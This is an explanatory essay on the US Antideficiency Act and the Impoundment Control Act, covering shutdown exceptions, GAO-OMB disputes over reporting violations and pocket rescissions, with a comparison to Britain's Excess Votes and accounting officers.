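| Securing the boats and sending staff home | Yes | The duty to close implies authority for the cost of closing |
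| Measuring a flooding river above a town | Yes | Delay would endanger lives |
| Mapping a riverbed for a report due next summer | No | Delay would not endanger life or property |

The flood team can work, but the Survey cannot pay them until it has an appropriation, because an exception only allows an agency to incur obligations. In a 2022 case that Pasachoff cites, a federal appeals court held that the government does not violate the main federal wage law by waiting until the lapse ends to pay such employees.

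### The emergency exception in practice

The agency decides, at least initially, whether its work meets the emergency test. It has a strong reason to say yes, because closing an office causes complaints the same day, while a finding that an open office should have closed may take years.

The Farm Service Agency, part of the Agriculture Department, sent its county office staff home after appropriations lapsed on 22 December 2018. The department's under secretary for farm production and conservation then directed the agency to bring them back, and they worked during the lapse. The department relied on the Antideficiency Act's exception for protecting property.

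GAO examined the recall at Congress's request and rejected this defence in June 2020. Neither the property exception nor any other covered the work, and the agency had no appropriation it could use to run the county offices. The recall therefore failed all three parts of the test.

GAO did not receive the department's report of the violation, for $53,040,426, until 16 January 2025, four and a half years after GAO's decision and almost six years after the recall. The decision evidently had some effect before then, since the agency rewrote its shutdown plan for fiscal year 2022 to take account of it. But the report came far too late to help Congress respond to the original shutdown. GAO's summary of the report identifies the official who gave the order but mentions no discipline.

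The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has repeated a practice that GAO found unlawful. During the 2018–19 shutdown, its staff opened and processed tax payments, arguing that this protected government property from loss. GAO agreed in 2021 that the IRS could keep the envelopes secure, but found that it had not shown why it also needed to process the payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS processed payments again in the 2025 shutdown and called this its longstanding position.

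Agencies have also used one exception to justify another. In the 2018–19 shutdown, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration treated temporary limits on fishing as an emergency measure. The National Archives then published the limits in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, reasoning that it could do whatever another agency's excepted work required. GAO rejected both justifications. If every excepted activity justified the activities that support it, one broad reading of an exception could keep several agencies open.

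An agency can violate the Act during a shutdown even when it spends money that hasn't lapsed. The Interior Department used visitors' recreation fees to keep national parks open in the 2018–19 shutdown, and GAO found that this violated the Act. On 1 October 2025 the department announced that it would use recreation fees again, according to Democracy Forward's *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025), a letter to GAO from a legal organisation that investigates and sues the government. Pasachoff cites GAO's work on the parks to show that agencies sometimes give GAO too little information to analyse a question.

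Courts have done little to define what work may continue during a shutdown, because a shutdown usually ends before a judge can rule. In 2020 a federal judge dismissed a union's challenge to the recall of tax staff for this reason. The judge still called it a "dubious claim" that processing tax returns was necessary for the safety of life or property, and suggested that officials had wanted to avoid the political trouble of late refunds.

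The House of Representatives, like the executive branch, reads the exceptions generously. Guidance for the House treats all "legislative activities" as excepted on constitutional grounds, and defines them broadly enough to include preparing bills and holding hearings. There are good reasons to keep a legislature open while it tries to end a lapse, but institutions tend to conclude that their own work must continue.

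### Military pay in the 2025 shutdown

Congress had enacted none of the 12 regular appropriations acts when fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025. The shutdown that followed lasted 42 full days and was the longest full shutdown in US history.

The Defense Department kept its troops on duty, apparently because a permanent law entitles them to pay whether or not Congress has appropriated the money. The troops could lawfully work, but their usual pay account had lapsed, so the department could not use it for the first payroll of the fiscal year, on 15 October. That day President Trump, as commander in chief, issued a memorandum directing the department to pay them from any money that remained available and had a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, but he did not name an account.

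The department then used multi-year money left over from its research, development, testing and evaluation appropriations, according to a document that a news organisation described as White House talking points. The Congressional Research Service relies on that document for this part of its account.

The legal argument had to overcome the rule applied in the Yucca Mountain case, that a specific appropriation excludes a more general one. The talking points accepted that Congress normally pays active-duty troops only from the military personnel accounts, and that no other account can be used for that purpose while those exist. But the personnel accounts had lapsed, and the talking points argued that they therefore "no longer exist as a matter of law" and that the general appropriation was available.

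The Congressional Research Service calls this reasoning apparently novel. It is unclear whether any Attorney General or Comptroller General had ever agreed that the lapse of a specific appropriation makes a general one available. The service also notes that an expired appropriation still exists, since it can be used to settle old obligations.

The reason for the rule gives the argument some support. An Attorney General explained in 1906 that when Congress specifies a year's sum for a purpose, it presumably means that sum to be all the money for that purpose. Congress had not yet specified any sum for military pay for fiscal year 2026.

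But under the White House's view, the department could use the research balance only because Congress had granted nothing for military pay. A single dollar for that purpose would have put the balance off limits. An agency would then have more freedom to choose its source of money when Congress fails to act than when Congress sets a low ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with an Act meant to keep spending decisions with Congress. In January 2026, in a decision about oversight of pandemic rental assistance, GAO repeated that an agency that runs short in a specific appropriation may not turn to a general one without express permission from Congress. Running short differs from a lapse, but the decision makes GAO less likely to accept the White House's view.

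The department also had to connect soldiers' pay with research. According to the talking points, troops who cannot meet "basic household needs" cannot make effective use of new technology. Agencies have wide latitude on this test, but the connection is still weak, because the same reasoning would let research money pay for almost anything soldiers' families need.

In its December 2025 letter, Democracy Forward asked GAO to investigate the troop payments and a reported $130 million private donation towards military pay. It also questioned the Coast Guard's purchase of two private jets for $172 million during the shutdown. These are allegations based mainly on press reports.

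### Who feels the pressure

During a lapse, the strict reading of the Act puts pressure on Congress as well as on the agency. If Congress does nothing, offices close and employees go unpaid, so members have a reason to agree on a new appropriation.

There is direct evidence that the threat of enforcing the Antideficiency Act sometimes gets Congress to pass funding. In 1980, disputes over abortion and other issues had delayed the temporary funding act, but Congress passed it on the afternoon of 1 October. GAO attributes the passage to a wish not to risk enforcement of the Antideficiency Act. Agencies had by then spent about $1.1 million preparing to close, slightly more than the late and split paychecks had cost a year earlier.

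GAO doubted that the threat of a shutdown would make appropriations more punctual, and the 42-day shutdown in 2025 suggests that the pressure can take a long time to work. The disagreement behind a lapse may not be about the amount of money. GAO found that most delays came from riders, which are amendments that use a spending bill to settle some other question. Disputes over public funding for abortion were the main cause of 66 days of gaps between fiscal years 1977 and 1981. The harm a shutdown would do gives bargaining power to a faction that can hold up the bill and to a President who can veto it.

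A permanent appropriation funds the salaries of members of Congress, so they are still paid during a shutdown. They cannot waive their pay because the law fixes the amount. Some members have proposed reducing or withholding it during a lapse.

Stretching an exception reduces the pressure to end a shutdown. Using research money to pay troops in October 2025 spared them a missed payday but also removed one of the strongest reasons for Congress and the President to settle quickly. Keeping parks open and tax refunds flowing has a similar but smaller effect. It is therefore hard to judge the exceptions only by the harm they prevent, because they may also prolong a shutdown.

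Congress could give agencies some spending authority by default when appropriations lapse. In 1981 GAO recommended a permanent law that would let agencies keep making commitments during a lapse but not pay for them until Congress acted. Employees would have kept working, as they did before 1980, but the law would have allowed it. Late pay would still have given Congress a reason to act quickly. GAO would have excluded programmes whose legal authorisation had expired or that Congress had expressly said should stop.

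A more recent bill, the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, would also provide the money. It would continue funding at the previous rate for two weeks at a time, renewing automatically until Congress passed an appropriation. Agencies would not need to stretch the emergency exception, and nobody could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. But a programme that one house no longer wanted to fund would also continue until both houses and the President agreed to end it, or Congress overrode a veto.

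## When the White House rejects the auditor's findings, 2019 to 2026

By March 2020, GAO had concluded in all but one of its decisions on the 2018–19 shutdown that agencies had lacked legal authority for what they did. GAO's *Testimony before the House Committee on the Budget* (2020) repeats a warning from many of those decisions that GAO would consider the same conduct in a later shutdown a knowing and willful violation, which is a crime. But GAO can't prosecute anyone, and the Justice Department has never prosecuted anyone under the Antideficiency Act. A GAO finding mattered partly because OMB's instructions then required the agency to send Congress a formal report, but OMB withdrew that requirement in June 2019.

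### One instruction, rewritten three times

Section 145.8 of Circular A-11, OMB's budget manual for agencies, covers violations that GAO finds. Under the 2014 edition, an agency had to report such a violation to the President, Congress and the Comptroller General. An agency that disagreed with GAO still had to report the violation and explain its position. Shirley Jones, a senior GAO lawyer, pointed to examples of such reports from as far back as 1987, according to Federal News Network's *Should you be concerned over OMB's decision* (2019).

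The 2019 edition required a report only if "the agency, in consultation with OMB, agrees that a violation has occurred". Later that year OMB's general counsel, Mark Paoletta, told agencies that they could still write to Congress if they disagreed with GAO.

Under President Biden, OMB restored the duty. In the 2023 edition, it maintained that GAO's legal opinions cannot bind the executive but still required agencies to report GAO's findings. OMB removed the duty again in August 2025 and does not appear to have issued a newer edition in 2026.

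| Edition | President | If the agency rejects GAO's finding | OMB's part in that judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | It must report and explain its position | None stated |
| 2019 | Trump | It may write to Congress but need not report | The agency consults OMB |
| 2023 | Biden | It must report and explain its position | The agency consults OMB |
| 2025 | Trump | It need not report | OMB and the agency decide together |

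The 2025 edition gives OMB more control than the 2019 edition did. OMB shares in the decision and also tells agencies to coordinate with it on any correspondence with GAO, "to ensure policy consistency". An agency whose own lawyers agree with GAO would find it harder to say so without OMB's approval.

An agency must still report a violation it disputes if the finding came from an inquiry that OMB requested. OMB therefore objects to GAO being able to trigger the duty to report, not to reporting disputed violations in general.

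### Can Congress's auditor bind the executive?

OMB's constitutional argument is that GAO belongs to the legislative branch, while the Constitution gives the President the job of carrying out the laws, which requires deciding what they mean. Paoletta wrote that OMB respects GAO's opinions as those of a coequal branch, but that the executive is not bound by them when the two branches read a law differently.

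The leading Supreme Court case for this view is *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 law on the budget deficit required the Comptroller General to calculate how much to cut from federal programmes and the President to order those cuts. The Court struck down the arrangement because Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office, and so could not give him power to execute a law. If GAO's opinions automatically bound agencies, Congress would again be directing the execution of a law through an officer it can remove.

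David Walker, a former Comptroller General, agreed that GAO's opinions are not legally binding, but added that the opinions of OMB's general counsel aren't either. Jones observed that GAO had always been in the legislative branch and that OMB was relying on authorities more than 30 years old. For most of that time, OMB had told agencies to report what GAO found.

*Bowsher* is weak support for removing the reporting duty. Under the 2014 and 2023 editions, an agency could reject GAO's reading as long as it told Congress that it disagreed and why. The Comptroller General in *Bowsher* determined the size of budget cuts, which is a very different power from triggering an agency's report to Congress.

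OMB has a better argument based on the text of the Antideficiency Act. The Act requires the head of an agency to report a violation, but it has no rule for a violation that only GAO believes occurred. GAO acknowledged this gap in its 2020 testimony and asked Congress to fill it. An agency that honestly concludes it obeyed the law can argue that it has nothing to report. On this reading, agencies had to report GAO's findings only because OMB instructed them to, and OMB could withdraw that instruction at any time.

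Individual officials may still have reason to worry. Doug Criscitello, a former chief financial officer of the housing department, told Federal News Network that the change could leave agencies spending money in ways GAO considers unlawful. The instruction has changed with each new president since 2019, so an official who relies on OMB's view may later face an administration that prefers GAO's.

### What GAO and Congress can do alone

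When GAO notifies Congress of a violation that an agency has not reported, the notice can include only the facts GAO gathered for its decision, so Congress doesn't learn whether the agency disciplined anyone or what it did to prevent a recurrence.

Congress can then use its own powers, such as cutting the agency's appropriation. For example, Congress had barred the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy from using appropriated money for bilateral projects with China, but the office did so anyway. In 2011 the Justice Department defended the office, arguing that the work furthered the President's constitutional powers. Weeks later GAO found that the office had violated both the ban and the Antideficiency Act. Congress later cut the office's appropriation by about 33%, according to GAO.

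Congress could make the cut without the executive accepting GAO's reading. But the cut needed a majority in both houses, and overriding a veto of such a bill takes two thirds of each house. A large cut is also easier to make to a small policy office than to an agency that pays benefits or runs prisons. After GAO's finding on the exchange of five Guantanamo detainees, the House voted 249 to 163 to condemn the Defense Department's actions, but the vote did not affect the department's funding.

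### The Energy Department does not answer

For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the Energy Department $137 million for wind energy and $318 million for solar. A continuing resolution kept those levels for all of 2025. In July 2025 the department published a spending plan that gave wind $29.8 million and solar $41.9 million, cuts of 78% and 87% that totaled about $383 million. The figures are from a press release by the two Democrats who asked GAO to investigate, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, which EIN Presswire reposted as *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*.

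The department may have violated the Antideficiency Act by giving some programmes more than Congress had provided, but spending too little on wind does not violate the Act. In early 2026, for example, the department offered $146.5 million of 2025 money for geothermal energy, although Congress had provided $118 million. If $118 million was a ceiling, the department could not lawfully commit the extra $28.5 million.

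On 4 June 2026, GAO decided that the department had to follow the amounts "referenced" in the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2024 appropriations. An agency can usually depart from such a statement, but these amounts were binding, evidently because the law had incorporated them.

GAO did not know whether the Department of Energy had exceeded its appropriations, because an offer of grants is not yet an obligation and neither the department nor OMB had answered GAO's questions (Marshall, 2026, *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*). GAO could conclude only that the department should report a violation "to the extent that" it had obligated or spent more than Congress appropriated. Murray and Kaptur announced that GAO had confirmed the administration broke the law, but GAO's finding on the Antideficiency Act was more cautious.

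Suppose Congress had divided the River Survey's grant into $70 million for operations and $30 million for equipment, and GAO asked how much the Survey had committed to equipment. If the Survey answered truthfully that it had committed $44 million, GAO would find a $14 million violation. If it didn't answer, GAO could say only that any commitment above $30 million would be a violation. An agency that expects to lose the legal argument may therefore do better by staying silent.

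In 2020, GAO had complained that agencies were replying late or not at all, and it suggested a legal deadline, with penalties or a duty to report for agencies that missed it. GAO has a right to agency records and can sue for them. In 2002, however, a judge dismissed Comptroller General David Walker's suit against Vice President Cheney for records of an energy task force, ruling that Walker lacked standing. Congress confirmed in 2017 that GAO may sue agencies for records. GAO could obtain the Energy Department's contracts this way, but a suit would take time and wouldn't make the department explain its reading of the law.

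### Emergency money, released in part

The 1985 deficit law at issue in *Bowsher* is still in force, as amended. It limits discretionary spending in certain years, but money that both Congress and the President designate as an emergency requirement effectively does not count towards the limit. In the continuing resolution for 2025, Congress provided that none of the emergency money would become available until the President had designated all of it.

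On 24 March 2025 President Trump designated only some of the money. The Justice Department, the housing department and NASA then committed and spent funds he had designated. GAO concluded in *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, a decision dated 17 November 2026, that a partial designation had released none of the money, so all three agencies had violated the Act by spending money before it was legally available.

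The condition presumably prevents the President from choosing which emergency items to fund. If each designation released its own share of the money, a president could refuse to designate the programmes he disliked and still spend the rest. GAO reads the condition as requiring him to designate every item or lose access to all the money.

The Justice Department and NASA told GAO that OMB would respond on their behalf, and the housing department had not replied before the decision. OMB sent GAO its legal views. The agencies had evidently acted on the opposite reading of the condition, under which the President could release part of the money.

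Under the 2025 instructions, OMB would help each of the three agencies decide whether to report a violation, although OMB had taken a legal position on the question before GAO decided it. If anyone suspected that an official had knowingly broken the law, the case would go to the Justice Department, which was itself one of the three agencies. GAO's decision came more than thirteen months after fiscal year 2025 ended, so it could not stop the spending.

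### Refusing to spend what Congress granted

The Antideficiency Act bars the executive from spending more than Congress granted, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits its power to spend less. Pasachoff describes the two acts together as making Congress's spending choices mandatory in both directions.

A president who wants to cancel money must ask Congress in a special message. According to GAO's guide *Impoundment Control Act*, the President may then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must release it if Congress does not pass a bill cancelling it in that time. The President may also delay spending within a fiscal year, but only for the few reasons for which OMB may hold money in reserve.

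On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump asked Congress to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) reports that $567 million of this came from programmes that had served refugees, asylum recipients and other non-citizens. Another $70 million was for grants and fellowships in foreign-language study. The administration argued that much of the money was no longer needed because illegal border crossings had fallen.

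A request this late is called a pocket rescission. The money expires before the 45 days are over, whether or not Congress agrees. In this case the House was also in recess until after the November elections. OMB withheld the money by changing the apportionments for the 11 accounts, although the apportionment power is meant to keep agencies from running out of money.

The White House argues that the 1974 law does not expressly forbid such a request. GAO rejected this argument four days later in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter to congressional leaders, noting that the law requires the President to make the money available unless Congress completes a bill to cancel it. GAO has the better reading, because under the White House's view the 45-day limit would protect a one-year appropriation for most of the year but not in its last six weeks. The amount was only about 0.04% of a year's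 discretionary spending, but the same method would work for any programme whose money is about to expire.

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, dismissed the letter the same day. According to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), he called GAO "hyper partisan" and claimed that its legal assessments depend on whether Democrats hold the White House. GAO ruled against the Obama administration over both the science office and the Guantanamo detainees, which is evidence against that claim. Vought also noted that Congress had recently tried to cut GAO's funding. GAO is independent of the agencies it audits, but Congress sets its appropriation, and the President's party may control Congress.

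Some Republicans objected to the cancellation, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee. Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* reports that Senate Democrats tried to block it and failed. In the same article, Devin O'Connor of the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the late request was an admission. The law requires the President to notify Congress as soon as he plans not to use money, so an administration that had been holding it back for some time should have sent its request earlier.

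### Why the courts rarely settle these disputes

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, expected litigation over the September cancellation, according to Boston 25 News. Unlike GAO, a court can bind the executive. But the plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and the dispute must still be live when the court decides it.

Overspending seldom injures anyone in particular. The recipients benefit, and a taxpayer's share of the loss is generally too small and widely shared to count as an injury. Soldiers had little reason to challenge their October 2025 pay, which the White House planned to fund with $8 billion of research money, according to MS NOW's *The White House has a shutdown escape hatch*.

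Congress itself may be the best plaintiff. In *House of Representatives v. Burwell*, the House sued over payments to health insurers under the Affordable Care Act. A federal district judge ruled in 2015 that the House had standing to challenge spending without an appropriation, because such spending injured its own constitutional power, but not to sue merely because the executive had misapplied a statute. A claim like the one against the Energy Department, which had appropriations but may have divided them wrongly, might therefore fail.

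The judge ruled against the payments in 2016 but suspended her order during the government's appeal. The payments continued until a new administration stopped them in October 2017, and the case was settled without a ruling from a higher court. In 2020 a federal appeals court also let the House sue over money for a wall on the Mexican border. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside as moot in 2021, after the next president had halted construction. Both cases show that a change of president can end a dispute before the courts settle the law. The House is also unlikely to sue when its majority supports the President.

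Refusing to spend does injure the people who would have received the money, but the 1974 law may not let them sue. In 2025 aid groups challenged an earlier pocket rescission, which cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money, finding a "sufficient showing" that the law did not allow the groups' lawsuit. It also gave weight to the President's conduct of foreign affairs. Roll Call reports that the Court stressed this was not a final ruling on the merits. The 2026 cancellation concerns domestic programmes, so the foreign-affairs argument would not apply, but plaintiffs would still have to show that they may sue.

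The 1974 law lets the Comptroller General sue for the release of withheld money, a power GAO lacks under the Antideficiency Act. But GAO must first notify Congress and wait 25 days of continuous session, and in September 2026 the money was available for only five more days.

### Proposals for reform

Pasachoff wants Congress to require more information about spending, tighten the limits on OMB and agencies, and strengthen GAO's powers to investigate under both statutes. She considers executive discretion inevitable and often good, but argues that Congress should control spending decisions more closely because the public has little part in them, they are less transparent than other administrative decisions, and courts can seldom review them.

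Many of her proposals were in bills that Democrats introduced in 2020 and 2021. Groups from across the political spectrum supported the bills, but in the House the bills got caught up in arguments about Trump, and members voted along party lines. The bills never got out of committee in the Senate. The appropriations committees had more success by putting a few of the reforms into annual spending acts, with some support from both parties. One was the 2022 requirement to publish apportionments, which Congress later made permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025).

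GAO's own proposals from 2020 would close specific gaps:

- Agencies would have to report a violation whenever GAO finds one, under the Act itself.
- Breaking a spending condition would violate the Act whether the condition was in an appropriation or in permanent law.
- The Justice Department would review every reported violation each year and tell Congress whether it warranted criminal charges.

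The change to the reporting duty would matter most in a dispute with the White House, because OMB could no longer cancel the duty by editing a circular. A president could still object that Congress was giving its auditor power over the executive. Letting agencies state their disagreement, as the 2014 and 2023 editions of the circular did, would largely answer that objection. The law would be much more open to challenge under *Bowsher* if it let GAO penalize agencies that ignored its letters. Even a sound reporting law would depend on the agency head obeying it, or on Congress responding if the agency head refused.

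The annual review of criminal charges conflicts with Candreva's advice to drop the criminal penalty so that agencies can report faster. Agencies file about 11 reports a year, so the extra work for prosecutors would be small. But if prosecutors declined every case, as seems likely for accounting mistakes, reporting this each year might weaken the deterrent that GAO wants to preserve.

After the September 2026 cancellation, Representative Brendan Boyle promoted a bill that would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires. OMB would have to release the River Survey's last $20 million by 2 July, one day after the final quarter begins. It could still pace the Survey's spending through most of the year, but it could no longer hold back a reserve for a late emergency. The Survey would have almost three months to sign contracts before a late request could stop it. A director who shared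 the President's aims could still let the time run out without signing any. Pasachoff's proposal to extend the Impoundment Control Act to delays in how agencies run their programmes would address part of this problem.

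## The British system: the auditor approves each release of money

GAO can tell Congress that an agency spent money unlawfully, but the money has usually gone by then. In Britain, the Treasury (the finance ministry) cannot draw money from the central fund for a department until the Comptroller and Auditor General has granted the Treasury a credit. According to HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Account 2014-15* (2015), this auditor is an officer of the House of Commons and leads the National Audit Office, which is independent of the government.

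### The limits Parliament votes

The British financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March. Parliament approves the government's Estimates, which set several limits for each department. Running costs and capital investment each have two limits, one for planned budgets and one for costs that are harder to predict. Another limit covers corrections to earlier years' costs, and the last covers cash. Each Estimate also has an "ambit", a list of the activities the money may pay for.

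According to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates 2022-23*, the main Estimates for that year reached Parliament on 23 June 2022, almost three months into the financial year. Parliament covers this gap by voting an advance before the year starts. In HM Treasury's *Vote on Account, 2023-24* (2023), the government requested a cash advance of £374.2 billion. Congress uses continuing resolutions for a similar purpose, but sometimes fails to pass one in time.

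Departments have one scheduled chance a year to change their limits, through a Supplementary Estimate. The government can present an extra one whenever Parliament is sitting, but only in "the most exceptional circumstances", according to HM Treasury's *Out-of-Turn Supplementary Estimates 2022-23* (2022).

The cash limit counts payments. The other limits count costs as the department incurs them, which for a purchase usually means on delivery, whereas an American agency counts the whole purchase when it signs the contract. A British department can exceed one of these other limits without paying anyone, because it must also count some costs that involve no payment that year, such as a fall in the value of a building. If it will probably have to pay compensation later, it must immediately record an estimate of the cost, known as a provision.

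### How the auditor releases the money

Tax revenue goes into the Consolidated Fund, the government's central fund at the Bank of England. To withdraw money that Parliament has authorised, the Treasury sends the auditor a requisition under section 15 of the *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866*, and the auditor grants a credit on the government's account. The Treasury then orders the Bank to pay departments out of that credit, and each order must specify the service the money is for. The Bank sends the auditor a daily account of its payments, and the Treasury sends a daily statement of their purposes. The auditor therefore approves the credit in advance and learns of the individual payments from these daily reports.

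The 1866 act made one official responsible for both controlling releases and auditing how departments used the money. Under the original section 15, in the Irish Statute Book's *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act, 1866*, the credits could not exceed the amount Parliament had granted. The present wording, which took effect in April 2001, has no express ceiling, but it applies only to sums that Parliament has authorised, which has much the same effect. Parliament used the same procedure for another group of payments in a 2008 law, *Payments from certain Exchequer accounts*.

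The auditor has little discretion. Under the current section 15, he "shall" grant the credit when the Treasury requests authorised money, so he can't refuse a request on the grounds that the spending is wasteful. For payments that did not need a yearly vote, the original act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let him grant a credit only "if satisfied of the correctness" of the request.

In the United States, the Treasury's warrant opens an agency's account without GAO's approval. A British-style check might have stopped the Affordable Care Act payments to insurers, because the auditor would first have had to identify Congress's authority for them. It would not have stopped the Housing Secretary's dining set or the Guantanamo transfer, because Congress had granted both departments money and they broke the law in how they used it.

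The British check might also be hard to adopt in the United States, because a court could hold under *Bowsher v. Synar* that approving the release of money is an executive power, which GAO may not exercise.

### From an overrun to an Excess Vote

After the year ends, each department prepares accounts and the auditor examines them. The legal deadline for sending him the accounts for the year to March 2026 is 30 November 2026, according to HM Treasury guidance (2025).

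If a department has exceeded a limit, the auditor qualifies his opinion on regularity and reports the reasons to the House of Commons. Regularity means that the department used its money as Parliament authorised. The Public Accounts Committee, made up of MPs, examines the cause and tells the House whether it objects to covering the excess. The government then asks for an Excess Vote, which authorises the spending retrospectively. According to the committee's report *Excess votes 2023-24*, the House votes without debate if the committee has no objection. An act of Parliament completes the process.

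A department that has enough savings or surplus income to cover the excess needs only a token vote of £1,000. An Excess Vote can also add an activity to the ambit after the department has spent the money.

The British auditor gives his opinion directly to Parliament, so a department that disagrees with his finding cannot keep it from Parliament. An American agency, by contrast, can reject GAO's finding if OMB agrees, and then send Congress no report.

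### The Ministry of Defence's missing liabilities

On 4 March 2026, the House of Commons approved £2,566,041,000 to cover the excesses for the year to March 2025, as Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 4th March 2026* (2026) records. The Ministry of Defence accounted for £2,564,517,000 of this, and the House of Lords for the other £1,524,000.

The ministry had recorded too little in its 2023-24 accounts for two kinds of future payment. The first was compensation for personal injuries, including hearing loss caused by noise, for which it had counted only the claims it had received. According to the National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts*, the ministry should also have estimated future claims once it accepted a duty of care after a legal case in July 2024.

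The second was the cost of resettling and compensating Afghans. Some had worked for or with the British government in Afghanistan. Others were at risk from the Taliban because a data breach in February 2022 had exposed their personal information. The government opened a separate resettlement route for them in April 2024. A super-injunction, a court order whose existence is secret, covered the breach. The ministry did not tell the National Audit Office about the breach until after the order ended in July 2025, so the auditor could not question the accounting in his 2023-24 audit.

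The ministry then had to correct the earlier accounts by £2.56 billion, which counted against the limit for earlier years' costs. It had not asked Parliament for any money under that limit, so the whole amount was an excess. HM Treasury's *Statement of Excesses 2024-25* (2026) acknowledges that the ministry "withheld" information from the National Audit Office. Secrecy may have protected people in danger, but that does not explain why the ministry could not have briefed the auditor confidentially, and the injury claims were not secret.

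The Public Accounts Committee recommended the Excess Vote and gave the ministry a month to explain how it would keep the auditor informed of such liabilities. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026), the ministry replied on 20 March, citing the exceptional circumstances of the data breach and describing new reviews of its liabilities. Parliament's act authorising the excess had become law two days before this reply.

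The auditor also qualified his opinion on the financial statements in the same accounts, because the ministry could not give him adequate records for £6.13 billion of unfinished projects carried out by the Atomic Weapons Establishment, a public body that helps deliver Britain's nuclear deterrent. He called this a limitation "imposed by management", according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence accounts 2024-25*. When the US Energy Department did not answer GAO's questions, GAO could make only a conditional finding. The British auditor also lacked the evidence to say what was wrong, but the ministry could not get a clean audit opinion without providing that evidence. A parliamentary committee then opened an inquiry into the accounts and planned to question the ministry's most senior official, according to UK Parliament's *Ministry of Defence Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*.

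### Five excesses in three years

| Year to March | Body | Limit | Excess | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Department of Health and Social Care | £139.9 billion | £946.4 million | A pay offer to health workers in March |
| 2024 | Department for Business and Trade | £950.6 million | £219.4 million | Higher compensation for postmasters, announced in March |
| 2024 | Ofqual, the exams regulator | £805,000 | £2.0 million | A lease that began earlier than planned |
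| 2025 | Ministry of Defence | Zero | £2,564.5 million | Liabilities missing from the previous year's accounts |
| 2025 | House of Lords | £2.5 million | £1.5 million | A fall in the recorded value of three properties |

The 2024 figures come from HM Treasury's *Statement of Excesses 2023-24* (2025). Ofqual's total includes £64,000 against a second limit, which was zero. The House of Lords' properties lost value because staff remeasured them and found less floor space.

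The health and business departments both exceeded their limits because of decisions the government made in March, after the Supplementary Estimates. Having only one scheduled chance to change the limits makes such breaches more likely, but it also means that a department must usually tell Parliament before the year ends if it expects to need more than its limit.

The British process is much faster than the American one. The health department exceeded its limit by 0.68%, and the Army National Guard exceeded its limit by 0.69% in fiscal year 2021. The Public Accounts Committee's *Excess Votes 2022–23* (2024) appeared 11 months after the department's financial year ended. GAO received the report on the Guard more than three years after fiscal year 2021 ended.

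Part of the difference is that the British committee needs the amount and the cause, while an American agency must also identify the officials responsible, consider whether they acted willfully and decide on discipline. The American record also includes small breaches of internal allotments and spending conditions, which an annual audit of a whole department could easily miss. The British timetable supports Candreva's view that reports would come faster if prosecution were not possible, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much faster.

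Parliament routinely forgives excess spending. The committee reported on excesses for every year from 2018-19 to 2022-23, and Parliament has since received requests for the next two years. Refusing would rarely achieve much, because the health workers were owed their pay and the postmasters were owed their compensation. Congress faces the same pressure to pay, but later funding does not erase a violation of the Antideficiency Act, as with the Federal Housing Administration's $1.5 billion overrun.

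### One official answers, unless a minister takes over

According to HM Treasury, every central government organisation must have an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who must be able to assure Parliament that the organisation handles public money properly. The accounting officer answers personally to the Public Accounts Committee. Under HM Treasury's *DAO 03/25 Guidance on Government investment and strategic support* (2025), the accounting officer of the department that pays for a deal remains responsible for the spending even if a minister from another department negotiates the deal.

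Ministers can still overrule their accounting officer. An accounting officer who believes an instruction conflicts with these duties must warn the minister. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions* describes this rule as it applies there. If the minister insists, the accounting officer asks for a written direction and then carries it out. Responsibility for the decision moves to the minister, and the papers go to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who normally informs the Public Accounts Committee.

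The health department used this procedure for its pay award in March 2023. The award would cost £2.48 billion for that year, and the department was already close to its limit. Its accounting officer could not approve an award that would cause an Excess Vote, so the department sought and obtained a direction from the minister. The government then knowingly exceeded a limit set by Parliament, and the committee did not object to making good the excess. American officials who knowingly committed more than their appropriation would risk prosecution, even with a cabinet secretary's written order.

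A direction lets officials object without defying their minister, and it gives the auditor a record while the decision is still recent. But it doesn't stop the spending, it works only if the accounting officer recognises the problem, and its force depends on whether the minister cares about criticism in Parliament. In the American system, responsibility can fall on much more junior staff, such as the 19 Agriculture Department technicians whose contracts went unrecorded. That may identify more precisely who made the mistake, but it can leave the people who designed the controls less accountable.

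### Commitments that the cash check misses

In none of the five recent excesses did a department exceed its cash limit. The same was true of the three Excess Votes in 2008-09, which totalled £23.9 billion, according to HM Treasury's *Statement of Excesses 2008-09* (2010). In all these cases, departments exceeded a limit that the auditor checks only after the year has ended. This is consistent with an effective control on cash, although departments may have had cash to spare.

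Suppose the River Survey works under British rules and has a grant of £100 million for the financial year ending on 31 March. In January, its director signs £60 million of contracts for delivery and payment the following summer. The auditor has no reason to withhold a credit, because the Survey doesn't need the cash that financial year. The contracts don't count as a cost that year either, because nothing has arrived. Under the Antideficiency Act, all £60 million would count in January.

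In the summer the auditor could refuse to release more than Parliament had granted for the new year. But the suppliers would have delivered by then, so Parliament would face a coercive deficiency if the new grant were too small.

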